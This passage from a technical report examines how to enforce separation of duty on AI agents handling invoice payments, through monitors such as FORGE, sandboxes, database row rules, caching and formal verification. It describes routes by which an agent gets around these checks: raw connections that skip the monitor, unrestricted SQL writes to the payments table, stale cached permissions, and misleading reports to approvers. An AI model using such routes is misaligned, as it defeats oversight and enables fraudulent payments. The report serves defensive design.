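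Zhang and colleagues got much worse results from CaMeL. Their adapted version completed only 18 to 31 percent of AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack, depending on the model, compared with 61 to 76 percent for ActGov. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to follow instructions it finds along the way, CaMeL completed no tasks and ActGov completed 43 to 67 percent. The adaptation may explain part of the gap. ActGov also had an advantage because its rules were developed using half of each benchmark's attack cases. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, ActGov's success rate with one model fell from 60 to 10 percent. This weakness would matter less to a finance department with three fixed tools, which could write rules for exactly those tools.

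### FORGE's event graph

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which places a monitor around an existing agent system and does not require a special planner. FORGE records what happens in a graph and checks each sensitive call against rules in Datalog.

Each node in the graph is an event, such as a message, a tool call or a tool result. An edge from event u to event v means that v may depend on u. Three kinds of order determine what may depend on what:

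- an agent's later events come after its earlier ones;
- an event comes after any message the agent received before producing it;
- a tool result comes after the call that requested it, and before any event that uses it.

Events that these rules leave unordered count as concurrent, so two agents working side by side do not taint each other just because one finished first. When a model produces a message, FORGE links it to every message in the model's input. The context of a call consists of all the events from which a path leads to it. For Thursday's payment, the graph should contain:

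```text
e1  Dana asks A1 to enter INV-7
e2  A1 writes the invoice and the note      depends on e1
e3  Omar asks B1 to pay INV-7
e4  B1 receives the invoice and the note    depends on e2, e3
e5  B1 proposes release_payment             depends on e3, e4
```

The path from e2 through e4 to e5 shows that Dana influenced the payment. When B1 proposes the call, FORGE pauses the call and identifies the message in which B1 proposed it. FORGE waits until the policy engine has received every event in the call's context, because an engine with an incomplete graph could miss e2. It then gives the engine facts about the call, the verified identity behind it and the graph. If the engine derives a denial, FORGE blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. As in Cedar, a denial overrides any permission. If the engine derives neither a denial nor a permission, a default applies.

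A rule that simply refused any payment with Dana in its context would block all her invoices, as the labels did. Palumbo and colleagues avoid this by checking where each argument could have come from. Adapted to the notation used earlier, their rule for destinations is:

```text
deny(A) :- sends_out(A), tainted(A),
           destination(A, V), !anchored(V).

anchored(V) :- user_request(Q), contains(Q, V).
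anchored(V) :- known_destination(V).
```

A destination is "anchored" if it appears in the user's request or in a list that the system's operator maintains. The engine refuses a tainted call if its destination isn't anchored. B1's call is tainted because B1 has read Dana's note. If the account number appears only in the note, the engine refuses the payment. If the number matches V-12's record, this rule allows the payment despite the taint. A second rule refuses any tainted call with an empty destination, because the first rule would have nothing to check.

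Some requests identify a target only indirectly, such as "delete the largest file". FORGE finds the largest file from the file list and refuses the call if the agent chose a different one. It could handle "pay V-12's oldest invoice" the same way.

Anchoring has two gaps in the payment example. Omar could copy the account number from Dana's note into his own request, which would anchor it. Dana could also have changed the vendor record, which the rule treats as a reliable source. To close the second gap, the department needs to know who wrote the account number in the record.

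### The two conditions of the guarantee

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a call the policy denies never runs, provided two conditions hold. The first is complete mediation, which means FORGE must intercept every relevant action before it has an effect. FORGE intercepts tool calls made through the agent frameworks it supports, as well as requests sent through two common Python web libraries. An agent that opened a raw network connection to the bank would bypass it.

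The second condition, faithful observation, requires that the facts given to the engine correctly describe the events, dependencies and identities that the policy uses. The link from e2 to e4 is the difficult one, because A1 saves a note in the invoice database on Monday and B1 reads it there on Thursday, without A1 sending B1 a message. FORGE's implementation links a tool result to the call that requested it and to any messages the tool took as input, but apparently not to the earlier call that stored the text. The invoice program would have to report that link, for instance by storing the author of each field, and the department would have to keep the graph from Monday to Thursday.

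An extra link may cause only an unnecessary refusal, but if the link to e2 is missing, B1's call looks free of Dana's influence. The guarantee also does not cover a badly written policy.

### What the FORGE tests found

Palumbo and colleagues compared four defences on AgentDojo, using a GPT-4o agent. They tested each defence on 97 tasks without an attack and 949 with one, and repeated the whole test five times. In the results below, the agent program also used a simple prompting defence, repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results.

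| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Prompting and a tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Prompting and FORGE with FIDES's rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Prompting and FORGE with provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The two sets of FORGE rules stopped attacks about equally well, but the provenance rules let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. This supports checking individual arguments instead of the whole conversation. The test is not a full comparison with FIDES, because it used AgentDojo's standard agent, apparently without FIDES's hidden variables.

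The tool filter limits the agent to the tools a model considers necessary for the task. The agent completed more tasks with the filter than with FORGE, and the filter stopped most attacks. It could not have helped with INV-7, because B1 needs `release_payment` to do what Omar asked.

Most of the attacks counted as successes against the provenance rules were attempts that FORGE had blocked. Attacks actually succeeded in 10 of 4,745 runs, and in each of these the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer. FORGE checks tool calls, not the agent's text, so it would also miss B1 telling Ines that "V-12 has confirmed the new account".

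GPT-4o is an old model, and these attacks might succeed less often against a newer one even without FORGE. The attackers in AgentDojo are outsiders, so the figures also don't measure how well FORGE would stop an employee like Dana.

FORGE was better at blocking attacks than at improving performance on ordinary tasks. It raised the average success rate of three newer models from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, but only from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on the retail tasks.

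The test closest to separation of duty used MALADE, a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. An agent could read drug labels from the United States Food and Drug Administration only if a supervisor had approved it and the user had the right role. An approval counted only for the agent instance that obtained it, so one agent couldn't use another's. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized requests for data. With FORGE, no unauthorized request succeeded, and the system still answered the question correctly in all 15 trials.

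When FORGE blocked a request, it told the agent to keep calling the registration tool until it got authorization. Palumbo and colleagues did this deliberately to test whether agents could recover from a refusal. The result shows that FORGE can make one step wait for another, but a payment approval would be worthless if an agent could get it by asking repeatedly.

### Requiring independent evidence

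For INV-7, the department needs an approval that does not depend solely on the maker's data, where the maker is the person who prepared the payment. The following rule is an illustration in the style of FORGE, not one that Palumbo and colleagues tested:

```text
from_maker(R, I) :- wrote(P, R), maker(P, I).
from_maker(R, I) :- copied_from(R, Q), from_maker(Q, I).

independent(I) :- approval(E, I), depends_on(E, T),
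                  contains_record(T, R),
                  confirms_account(R, I), wrote(_, R),
                  !from_maker(R, I).

deny(A) :- pays(A, I), !independent(I).
```

The first two lines mark every record that the maker wrote and every record copied from one of those. The middle rule checks whether an approval depends on at least one unmarked record that has a known author and confirms the destination account. If there is no such record, the last rule refuses the payment. Ines may read Dana's note, but it can't be her only evidence. B1's summary doesn't help either, because Omar's agent wrote it using an account number copied from Dana.

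The rule follows only `copied_from` links in the event graph. If it followed every link, it would mark a letter from V-12's bank as Dana's when B1 looked it up after reading the invoice, because the lookup depends on the invoice. However, someone must record the copying. If the link from B1's summary to the note is missing, the summary appears independent. It is safer to accept only a few kinds of evidence, such as a confirmation from the bank or a record of a call to V-12 on a phone number that was on file before the change.

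Extra links also make the illustrative rule less strict, because it allows a payment when it finds a link to good evidence. Palumbo and colleagues can treat extra links as harmless because a taint rule refuses a call when it finds a link, so extra links only make it stricter. If the approval page displays the bank's letter and Ines never opens it, the graph still shows that her approval may depend on the letter. The program should therefore compare the account number in the letter with the one in the payment, and not leave the comparison to Ines or to a model.

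*APPA* (2026) comes close to combining such checks with separation of duty. Each tool has a contract that can set a minimum trust level for the tool's inputs, require or forbid an earlier event, and require an approval. If the event history identified people and invoices, a contract for `release_payment` could reject a call when the same person had entered the invoice through `enter_invoice`, or when the account number came from an untrusted note.

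A confirmed account number proves that the money would go to V-12, but not that V-12 delivered anything. If Dana is working with someone at V-12, the invoice will be false even though the bank's letter is genuine. The department could also ask for a delivery record from the warehouse and check that Dana could not have written that either.

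## Shell, SQL and code-execution tools

Checks on an invoice's approval and bank details protect the payment only if it goes through `release_payment`. Suppose the finance department also gives A2 a tool called `run_sql` for preparing spending reports. The tool runs the SQL it is given, using an account that can read and write. The payment application keeps its pending payments in the same database, and the nightly bank run pays all of them. A2 could then use `run_sql` to add a payment for an invoice that Dana entered. R1 would not apply, because it covers only calls to `release_payment`.

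### One call, many actions

`release_payment` does one thing, and its argument identifies one invoice, so the engine can look up that invoice's history. The effect of a call to `run_sql` or a shell, a program that runs text commands, depends on the text in the call. A single call might read one table, change five others or start a script that someone wrote last week, but the engine makes only one decision for the whole call.

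Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, measured how much agents put into one shell call. On TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates work at a software company, agents with only a shell used a median of four commands per call, and in 94.3 percent of calls they used features that combine commands or control how those commands run. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, the median call had 12 lines of code.

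The engine could read a command's text before running it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans an agent's generated code for calls to sensitive tools and pauses for approval if it finds one. This would catch a program that calls `release_payment` by name, but not one that writes to the payments table. A command's effect can also depend on files and settings that its text doesn't show. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a check that the agent cannot reach or alter, but acknowledges that even this check cannot recover hidden meaning from free text.

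### The smallest group that can pay INV-7

A better test of R1 to R3 is to ask who can get INV-7 paid by any route. AuthorityLens, by Chen and colleagues, answers this question for its 599 outcomes in coding agents. A group is minimal if it can bring about an outcome but could not do so without any one of its members. Let m(x) be the size of the smallest such group for outcome x. Two numbers then describe a system:

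v = achievable outcomes / all outcomes

m̄ = average of m(x) over the achievable outcomes

For the finance department, take three outcomes: someone records INV-7, someone changes V-12's bank account, and INV-7 gets paid, starting before anyone has recorded it. Dana and Omar can enter invoices and release payments, and only Ines can approve them. Counting people and not agents gives these results:

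| System | Record INV-7 | Change V-12's account | Pay INV-7 | v | m̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No way to pay | 1 | 1 | Impossible | 0.67 | 1 |
| Three tools with R1 to R3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.67 |
| The same, plus `run_sql` for A2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the three tools, the only minimal group for paying INV-7 is Dana, Omar and Ines. With `run_sql`, Dana can pay it alone, so the group of three can still pay it but is no longer minimal. The rules haven't changed, and every call to `release_payment` still gets the right decision.

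The first row shows why Chen and colleagues advise reading the two numbers together. A system that cannot pay at all has the same m̄ as one in which Dana can pay alone. The average can also hide a serious problem when there are many outcomes. If all 599 outcomes were achievable and one fell from three participants to one, m̄ would drop by only about 0.003. The department should therefore check m(x) for each sensitive outcome.

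### Permission modes in three coding agents

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Codex. Of 597 outcomes, 279 need both the assistant and a reviewer in approval mode, but the assistant can achieve them alone in Full Access mode. This was the main effect of Full Access, which made only two more outcomes achievable.

OpenCode has a Plan mode for planning and a Build mode for making changes. Plan mode blocks the main agent's ordinary file editor but leaves the agent a shell, which can also change files. One participant could bring about the same 537 outcomes in both modes. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, which reduced the achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

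Chen and colleagues distinguish request checks, which determine whether a particular command is admitted, from resource boundaries, which limit what any admitted command can reach. They found gaps in the request checks of both Codex and OpenCode. Codex restricted admitted commands with a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and connections a program can use, so deleting a file outside the agent's workspace still required a reviewer. OpenCode had no sandbox around its shell, so the agent could delete such a file without a reviewer. R1 on `release_payment` is a request check, so it also needs a resource boundary behind it.

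The figures show what participants could do, not how often they would do it, and they apply only to particular versions of the three products. Chen and colleagues also note that if they missed a route to an outcome, the true number of participants may be lower. The department's figure of three for INV-7 has the same weakness until someone checks every account that can write to the payments table.

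### What a gate and a sandbox stopped

Jing measured how much a sandbox adds to a gate that checks commands. The results below cover 117 disguised dangerous operations, leaving out five that could not have run on any system:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the command text | 43.6% |
| Full gate | 30.8% |
| Full gate and operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

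Jing again counted a request for approval as permission, so the gate might have stopped more attacks if an independent person had answered the requests. The last step is the cleanest comparison because only the sandbox changed. Another version of the gate accepted only structured requests with a named operation and typed arguments, and 22.2 percent of the 18 attacks against it succeeded. Eighteen attacks are too few to give much evidence on whether structured requests are safer.

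The version with the sandbox wrongly refused 6 of 54 normal tasks (11.1 percent). The gate refused none of them. The gate allowed work in a temporary folder that the agent could not write to under the sandbox, so a task could pass the gate and then fail. A finance department would have the same problem if its policy let A2 save a report in a folder that the sandbox blocked.

The 7.7 percent figure comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it (7.6 percent) took effect. The close match is partly luck, because the five attacks that succeeded were all different from the five the model predicted. A direct test gives stronger evidence. Jing ran 88 attacks with the sandbox on and again with it off, and 45 ran only when it was off, while none ran only when it was on.

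These attacks targeted files and computer settings, not payments. A sandbox can stop A2's code from connecting to the payment database, which removes Dana's one-person route. But if A2 needs that connection for reports, the sandbox has no information about who entered INV-7, so it cannot apply R1.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by enforcing rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions. It does this in the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to files and networks. One such rule stops an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed. ActPlane also covers the scripts and programs the agent starts, which tool-call checks miss. On a benchmark of such rules, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives, and it slowed agent workloads by 1.9 percent.

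This is useful for an agent that needs a shell, but it would be hard to enforce R1 this way. The kernel can detect that a process has connected to the payment server, but not which invoice the process is paying or that A2 acts for Dana.

### Which remedies restore the rules

A remedy restores separation of duty if paying INV-7 again requires at least three people. Other measures may reduce the harm but still let Dana pay it alone.

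| Remedy | Effect on Dana's one-person route | Restores separation of duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace `run_sql` with narrow tools | Removes it | Yes, if A2 has no other access to the database |
| Read-only database account | Removes it | Yes, if A2 has no other account that can write |
| Row rules in the database | Applies the rules to it | Yes, if the database can identify the person |
| Sandbox | Removes it only by blocking the connection | Otherwise limits damage |
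| Payment credentials outside the agent | Removes it | Yes, if their holder checks every payment |
| Check in the payment application | Does not affect direct database writes | Only if the application is the sole writer |
| Logs and rate limits | Leave it open | No, they only limit damage |

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, makes a similar distinction in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. It says that logging and rate limits do not prevent an agent from misusing excessive powers but can limit the damage. For INV-7, they may not limit it by much, because a limit of ten payments an hour would still let through one false payment of 48,000 euros.

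### Narrow tools and their cost

OWASP advises against open-ended tools such as shells where a narrower one would do. For example, if an agent needs to write a file, a tool that only writes files is safer than a shell command. A2 could use a `spending_report` tool that takes a vendor and a date range for its reports. The department must also block all calls to `run_sql`. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* points out that hiding a tool from the agent's list does not stop calls to it.

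An organization should also check what its database products allow by default. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Reference*, new database instances allow SQL statements through the `execute_sql` tool by default. The documentation for a similar tool, *mysql-execute-sql*, says that it is for developers working with a human in the loop and that production agents shouldn't use it.

Narrow tools can make an agent less capable. Mak and colleagues compared a shell with typed tools, which each perform a fixed function with defined arguments. They also tested a middle option, in which the model writes a program that can act only by calling the typed tools. The table gives average scores in percent:

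| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programs over typed tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell only | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |

The shell also used 19 to 72 percent fewer tokens than typed tools, which explains why a company might want to give its agents one. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell where the company can isolate it, and programs that call typed tools where security or compliance rules require a fixed list of actions.

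Part of the gap on TheAgentCompany may come from the quality of the typed tools. The benchmark provides none, so Mak and colleagues built 60, and models might have scored higher with a better set. The benchmark's tasks also vary much more than invoice payment does. A1, A2 and B1 need only a few functions, so they would probably lose little without a shell.

Restricted programs suit separation of duty if the runtime sends each function call through the enforcement point. If A2 wrote a loop to pay twenty invoices, the engine would check each payment and refuse those for invoices Dana had entered. Mak and colleagues did not test this arrangement with a policy engine. The program also needs to handle a refusal partway through the loop, so that it doesn't report all twenty invoices as paid.

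### Permissions and row rules in the database

If A2 must write its own queries, the simplest remedy is a database account with read-only access. The database then rejects any attempt to add a payment, however the call is worded. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that generated SQL needs less sandboxing than code in a general language such as Python, partly because databases have their own access rights. Having the user approve every query would be a poor substitute. The same paper calls this impractical because the number of requests grows with the agent's work, and for R3 the user would often be the wrong person to approve them.

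Even read-only access is too much when reading is itself the conflicting action, as under the Chinese Wall policy. An account that can read both banks' files would let Dana's agents violate it without changing any data. Row-level security can help. *Compliance in Databases* (2026) explains that products such as PostgreSQL and SQL Server can automatically add a condition to each query so that a user gets only the permitted rows.

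Row rules can also apply to new data. In PostgreSQL, R1 could look like this, assuming that each invoice has one recorded enterer:

```sql
CREATE POLICY r1 ON payments AS RESTRICTIVE
FOR INSERT WITH CHECK (
  EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM invoices
    WHERE invoices.id = payments.invoice_id
      AND invoices.entered_by <> responsible_person()
  )
);
```

The database accepts a new payment only if it finds the invoice and the invoice was entered by someone other than whoever is creating the payment. `RESTRICTIVE` means this condition must hold in addition to any other rule that permits the payment. If `entered_by` is empty, the comparison fails and the database refuses the payment. The department would need the same condition for changes to existing payments, and R2 would still need a lock against simultaneous calls.

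The rule depends on `responsible_person()`, a function that the department would have to write. It should identify the person from the verified database login, never from a value that the query can set, so Dana's and Omar's agents must have separate logins. The agents' accounts must not own the table or have permission to change its rules, and only the invoice program should be able to write `entered_by`.

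### Credentials and the payment application

The department can also keep the payment credentials away from A2. A gateway or payment service holds them and uses them only after the policy engine allows a `release_payment` call. A2 may then have a shell for other work, because nothing it runs there can log in to the payment system. This fails if the service attaches its credentials to any request A2 sends, because A2 can then make forbidden payments without ever seeing the credentials.

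OWASP recommends that agents act on other systems as the specific user, with only the permissions the task requires. The payment application can then identify Dana, but it still has to check the invoice's history to enforce R1, because she may hold permission for both steps.

OWASP also recommends complete mediation of requests to the systems behind the tools. A check in the payment application comes close to this for INV-7, but a direct write to the payments table bypasses it. The application therefore needs to be the only program whose account can write to the table. Then A2 can keep a read-only `run_sql` for its reports, and INV-7 again can't be paid without Dana, Omar and Ines.

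A database administrator may still be able to write to the table alone, with or without an agent. The department should not let agents act for anyone with that access. It can also ask its bank to require two people outside the database team to confirm each payment run, since that check happens after the payments have left the database. The two people would need to compare the payments with the approved invoices, because checking only the run's total would not reveal one false payment.

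## Latency and caching

If the gateway and the payment application both apply R1 to R3, every payment waits for two checks. Skipping some checks or reusing old decisions can reduce the wait, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that both leave openings for attackers. Most measurements suggest that neither is necessary for payments.

### Where the time goes

To check a payment, the enforcement point sends a request to the engine, verifies the caller's identity and looks up the invoice and the action history. The engine then evaluates the rules, and the system records the decision.

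He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, timed most of these steps in their own prototype, which uses OPA to check changes that agents propose to cloud servers. Over 10,000 simulated requests, the median check took 12.4 milliseconds (ms):

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Restoring hidden identifiers and fetching data | 2.1 ms |
| Evaluating the rules in OPA | 6.8 ms |
| Comparing the agent's stated reason with the facts | 2.3 ms |
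| Hashing and recording the decision | 1.2 ms |

Rule evaluation took more than half the time here, but in other systems it takes a small part of the total. In tests of *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine that tracks an agent's earlier steps, rule evaluation took less than 1 ms, while intercepting the call through a proxy and logging it added about 15 to 45 ms.

Network travel can take longer than the rest of the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports 0.006 to 0.030 ms for a local decision, compared with a reported 53 ms for another system's lookup in a cloud registry. To avoid network delay, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* recommends running the engine beside the agent. This placement would help less with R2, because the check still has to query the main database for Dana's last edit of V-12.

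Verifying a signature takes about 0.09 ms, according to *Authenticated Workflows* (2026). Issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds in the five-plane design, so A2 should reuse its token until it expires instead of requesting a new one for every call.

Logging a decision can take longer than making it. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), checking an agent's access to a tool took 1 to 2 microseconds and writing the audit record took 39 to 56 microseconds, even though the test kept everything in memory. A system can write its decision log in the background, as *Authenticated Workflows* does, but not the reservation that protects R2, because the next check may need it immediately.

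### Sixty calls

Suppose an agent makes 60 tool calls in one task, with one model turn before each. Zheng and colleagues put a model turn at 2 to 10 seconds, so the model turns alone would take 2 to 10 minutes. The table compares that with the time the checks add.

| Time per check | Added to the task | Relative to 2-second turns | Relative to 10-second turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.06 seconds | 0.05% | 0.01% |
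| 20 ms | 1.2 seconds | 1% | 0.2% |
| 200 ms | 12 seconds | 10% | 2% |

*Persona-Execution Separation* reports even longer waits, with a median of 4.6 to 29.2 seconds for a whole round of work, depending on the model. The model call took nearly all of that time.

The checks become more noticeable when one program makes many calls without returning to the model. If A2 writes a loop that pays 20 invoices, a 200 ms check on each payment adds 4 seconds to a program that might otherwise finish almost at once.

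Asking a language model to judge each call is much slower than evaluating a rule. In *Parallax* (2026), evaluating simple rules took under 1 ms, while a review by Claude Haiku 4.5 took a median of 2,089 ms, so sixty such reviews would add about two minutes.

### Benchmarks of the engines

*Cedar* (2024), a paper by the language's own developers at AWS, contains the best-known comparison of policy languages. It compares Cedar with Rego and OpenFGA on three sample applications. The table shows how many times faster Cedar's median decision was than Rego's or OpenFGA's, averaged over the tested data sizes.

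| Application | Compared with OpenFGA | Compared with Rego |
|---|---|---|
| File sharing, modelled on Google Drive | 28.7 | 60.4 |
| Code hosting, modelled on GitHub | 34.4 | 80.8 |
| TinyTodo, a shared to-do list | 35.2 | 42.8 |

These results are for old versions of all three products, and the workload suited Cedar. Each application depends on nested groups or folders, which Cedar and OpenFGA handle natively. The Rego version had to search the group structure on every request, and the developers acknowledge that computing it in advance helps Rego a lot. They also tested OpenFGA with an in-memory store meant mainly for debugging. R1 to R3 involve no nested groups, so the ratios are weak evidence of how the engines would compare on INV-7.

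The absolute times matter more to the finance department. In the largest file-sharing test, the median decision took 5 microseconds in Cedar and 676 in Rego. Over 60 calls, the difference adds up to about 0.04 seconds. The test kept all rules and data in memory and excluded network delays and database lookups, which usually take longer than a decision in either engine.

In *ARCADE*, Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte (2026) give newer figures for whole database workloads instead of single checks. They connected MySQL and PostgreSQL to a separate Cedar server. On TPC-C, a standard database benchmark, throughput fell by less than 3.9 percent for MySQL and 1.3 percent for PostgreSQL.

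ARCADE saves time by calling Cedar only when the database's own permissions deny a request. This would be a serious gap for R1, because if Dana's account already had permission to add payments, the database would accept her payment without calling Cedar. The department would have to remove that permission so that Cedar checked every payment against the rule.

Decisions also take longer as the number of rules grows if the engine reads them one after another. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) tested this with the matching rule always last. The median decision took 0.06 ms with 10 rules and 17.2 ms with 5,000. With 5,000 rules, one decision in twenty took more than 108 ms. If the enforcement point fails closed, a time limit based on the median would therefore block some legitimate payments.

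Cedar can use policy slicing to avoid reading every rule. An index selects only the rules that could apply to a given person or resource. The index works only for rules that name that person or resource in their opening lines. A set of three rules doesn't need an index, but a department that loaded all 98,532 rules SAP generates for risk P086 would need one.

### Searching a growing history

A check can also slow down as the action history grows. An early version of Jing's system took 4 to 6 ms per check with an empty ledger, but it searched the ledger file from the beginning, so each new line made the search a little longer. The table gives the lookup times at 50,000 lines, before and after Jing changed the program to search backwards from the end of the file.

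| Record sought | Original search | Search from the end |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 163.83 ms | 0.83 ms |
| Oldest | 676 ms | 228 ms |

The slower lookup is more relevant to separation of duty. When Omar asks to pay INV-7, R1 requires checking that he never entered it. If the payment is legitimate, there is no matching entry to find, so the search would have to read the whole file. At 228 ms each, 60 such searches would take nearly 14 seconds. A search for R2 could stop after reading back 30 days.

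Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines within a month or two. The finance department can avoid the problem with an `entered_by` field for R1 and a database index on person and vendor for R2. It should still repeat its timings as the history grows, using a test program that doesn't read the history. Part of the apparent slowdown in Jing's day-long runs came from the test program, which read the entire ledger to find a single record.

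### What a denial costs

FORGE, the monitor that checks calls against a graph of earlier events, shows how a fast check can still lead to a slow task. Palumbo and colleagues measured a median authorization time of 0.19 ms at the monitor with 32 agents running at once. Measured from the agent's program, which includes transport, it was 0.72 ms. Whole tasks were affected much more:

| Test | Mean time without FORGE | Mean time with FORGE |
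|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 67.1 seconds | 70.7 seconds |
| Retail customer service | 63.8 seconds | 63.6 seconds |
| Drug-safety questions (MALADE) | 59.4 seconds | 67.3 seconds |
| AgentDojo, provenance rules | 5.9 seconds | 7.7 seconds |
| AgentDojo, FIDES's rules | 5.9 seconds | 10.2 seconds |

Much of the extra time comes from denials. When FORGE blocks a call, the model has to process the reason, choose a next step and often make another call. In the MALADE test, FORGE blocked 40 calls over 15 trials. If those denials caused all the extra time and expense, each added about half a US cent and 3 seconds, which is thousands of times longer than the check takes.

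The extra turns were often worthwhile. In the airline test, 52 of the 68 trials with a denial still succeeded, as did 108 of 131 in the retail test.

For the finance department, the wording of a denial probably matters more than the engine's speed. If A2 receives only "access denied" for INV-7, it may try other arguments for several turns. A message saying that Dana entered this invoice and someone else must release it gives A2 a reason to stop after one turn.

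Keeping the agent from attempting a forbidden call takes even less time. The Sapien tests included a simpler system that put the list of permitted tools in the agent's prompt. On AgentDojo, it blocked only one call across all models, because the agents seldom tried tools that weren't on the list. The department could similarly give A2 a list of unpaid invoices that leaves out those Dana entered. The engine must still check each payment, since A2 may ignore the list or the list may be out of date.

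### What can be cached

A cache stores a result so the system can reuse it without repeating the work. Whether reuse is safe depends on what could change in the meantime.

| Item | Cache it? | Discard it when |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled rules | Yes | The policy version changes |
| List of payment staff | For a few minutes | The list changes or the time runs out |
| Denial under R1 | Yes | The rules or exceptions change |
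| Denial under R2 | Yes, if the conflicting action is complete | 30 days have passed since that action, or the rules change |
| Denial under R3 | No | |
| Denial because of missing data | No | |
| Permission to pay | No | |

Compiled rules are the easiest to cache because they stay the same until someone publishes a new version. The staff list changes rarely, but if Dana leaves the payment team at 10:00 and the cache lasts five minutes, she can still release payments until 10:05.

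The register of agents needs more care because a stale copy can cause errors that outlast it. Suppose an administrator reassigns A1 from Dana to Omar while the enforcement point holds an old copy of the register. If A1 then enters an invoice for Omar, the history will list Dana as the person who entered it. R1 would later let Omar pay that invoice, even long after the cached copy had expired. The enforcement point should either get the person's identity from A1's verified token or discard its copy of the register before a reassignment takes effect.

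Denials are safer to reuse than permissions because an outdated denial only delays a payment. Dana's entry of INV-7 stays in the history, so the engine can reuse the same denial each time A2 retries. The R3 denial can become outdated because Ines may approve the payment a minute later.

### How a cached permission goes wrong

Suppose Omar entered INV-9, a 6,000-euro invoice from V-12, so R3 does not apply. Dana has neither edited V-12 nor paid it in the past 30 days.

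1. At 10:00, A2 asks whether Dana may pay INV-9. The engine answers yes, and the enforcement point caches the answer for ten minutes.
2. At 10:03, A1 changes V-12's bank account for Dana. R2 allows the edit because she has not yet paid V-12.
3. At 10:05, A2 proposes the payment. The enforcement point finds the cached answer and lets the call run without asking the engine, and the money goes to the new account.

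A new check at 10:05 would have found the edit and refused the payment. The enforcement point also skipped the reservation that guards against simultaneous calls, because it used the cached answer.

A shorter expiry time makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. Even if the answer expired after ten seconds, two of Dana's agents could easily make both calls in that time.

The alternative is invalidation, deleting a cached answer as soon as a fact behind it changes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes caching decisions by agent, tool and scope, and discarding them when the context changes. For R2, A1's edit has to delete an answer stored for A2, so the cache must also record that the answer depends on Dana and V-12. An edit made through a web form must also trigger the deletion. If the invalidation message arrives after the payment check, the engine uses the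 outdated answer and the payment goes through.

The department could instead keep a counter for each person and vendor, increase it with every edit, and accept a cached answer only if the counter hasn't changed. But the enforcement point would have to read the counter from the main database, and it could read the date of Dana's last edit just as quickly, so reliable caching saves almost no time for R2.

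### Partial evaluation and batch checks

Partial evaluation is a safer way to prepare a decision in advance. The engine works through the parts of the rules that it can already settle and keeps the remaining conditions. Once it knows that Dana belongs to the payment staff and wants to release a payment, these remain:

```text
someone other than Dana entered the invoice
Dana has not edited the vendor in the past 30 days
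the amount is at most 10,000 euros, or an independent person approved it
```

The enforcement point can cache these conditions until the rules or Dana's role change, because it still tests them against current facts for each payment. The department could also produce A2's list by turning the first condition into a database query that finds the invoices Dana didn't enter. With only three rules, the time saved on each payment would be tiny.

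A batch check sends several queries to the engine in one request. If each trip takes 20 ms, checking 20 invoices separately takes 0.4 seconds, while a batch needs only one trip. But calls that are acceptable separately may break a rule together. For example, a batch containing an edit of V-12 and a payment to V-12, both for Dana, would pass R2 if the engine compared each call only with the existing history.

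Limits on totals have the same problem. Dana's exception at the small branch allows up to 500 euros per invoice and 2,000 euros per month. Five invoices of 450 euros are each within the monthly limit, but they total 2,250 euros. The engine must take the calls in order and count each one it allows before deciding the next. If it does not, A2 should use the batch only to plan its work, and the enforcement point should check each payment again when A2 proposes it.

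## Proving and testing that a policy set separates duties

The finance department can test R1 by having A2 attempt some forbidden payments, but no set of tests covers every combination of people, invoices and missing fields. If the rules are written in Cedar, a program can check all the combinations at once.

### Turning R1 into a formula

That program is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical constraints. For a whole number x with x > 5 and x < 7, it returns x = 6. For x > 5 and x < 4, it returns "unsatisfiable" because no value of x meets both constraints.

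Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, describes how AWS turns Cedar rules into such constraints. The translation needs a schema, a description of the data the rules can use:

```text
entity Group;
entity User in [Group];
entity Invoice { entered_by?: User };
action release_payment appliesTo { principal: User, resource: Invoice };
```

The question mark means that an invoice may lack the field. The translation then works as follows:

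1. The person and the invoice in the request become unknowns, p and i.
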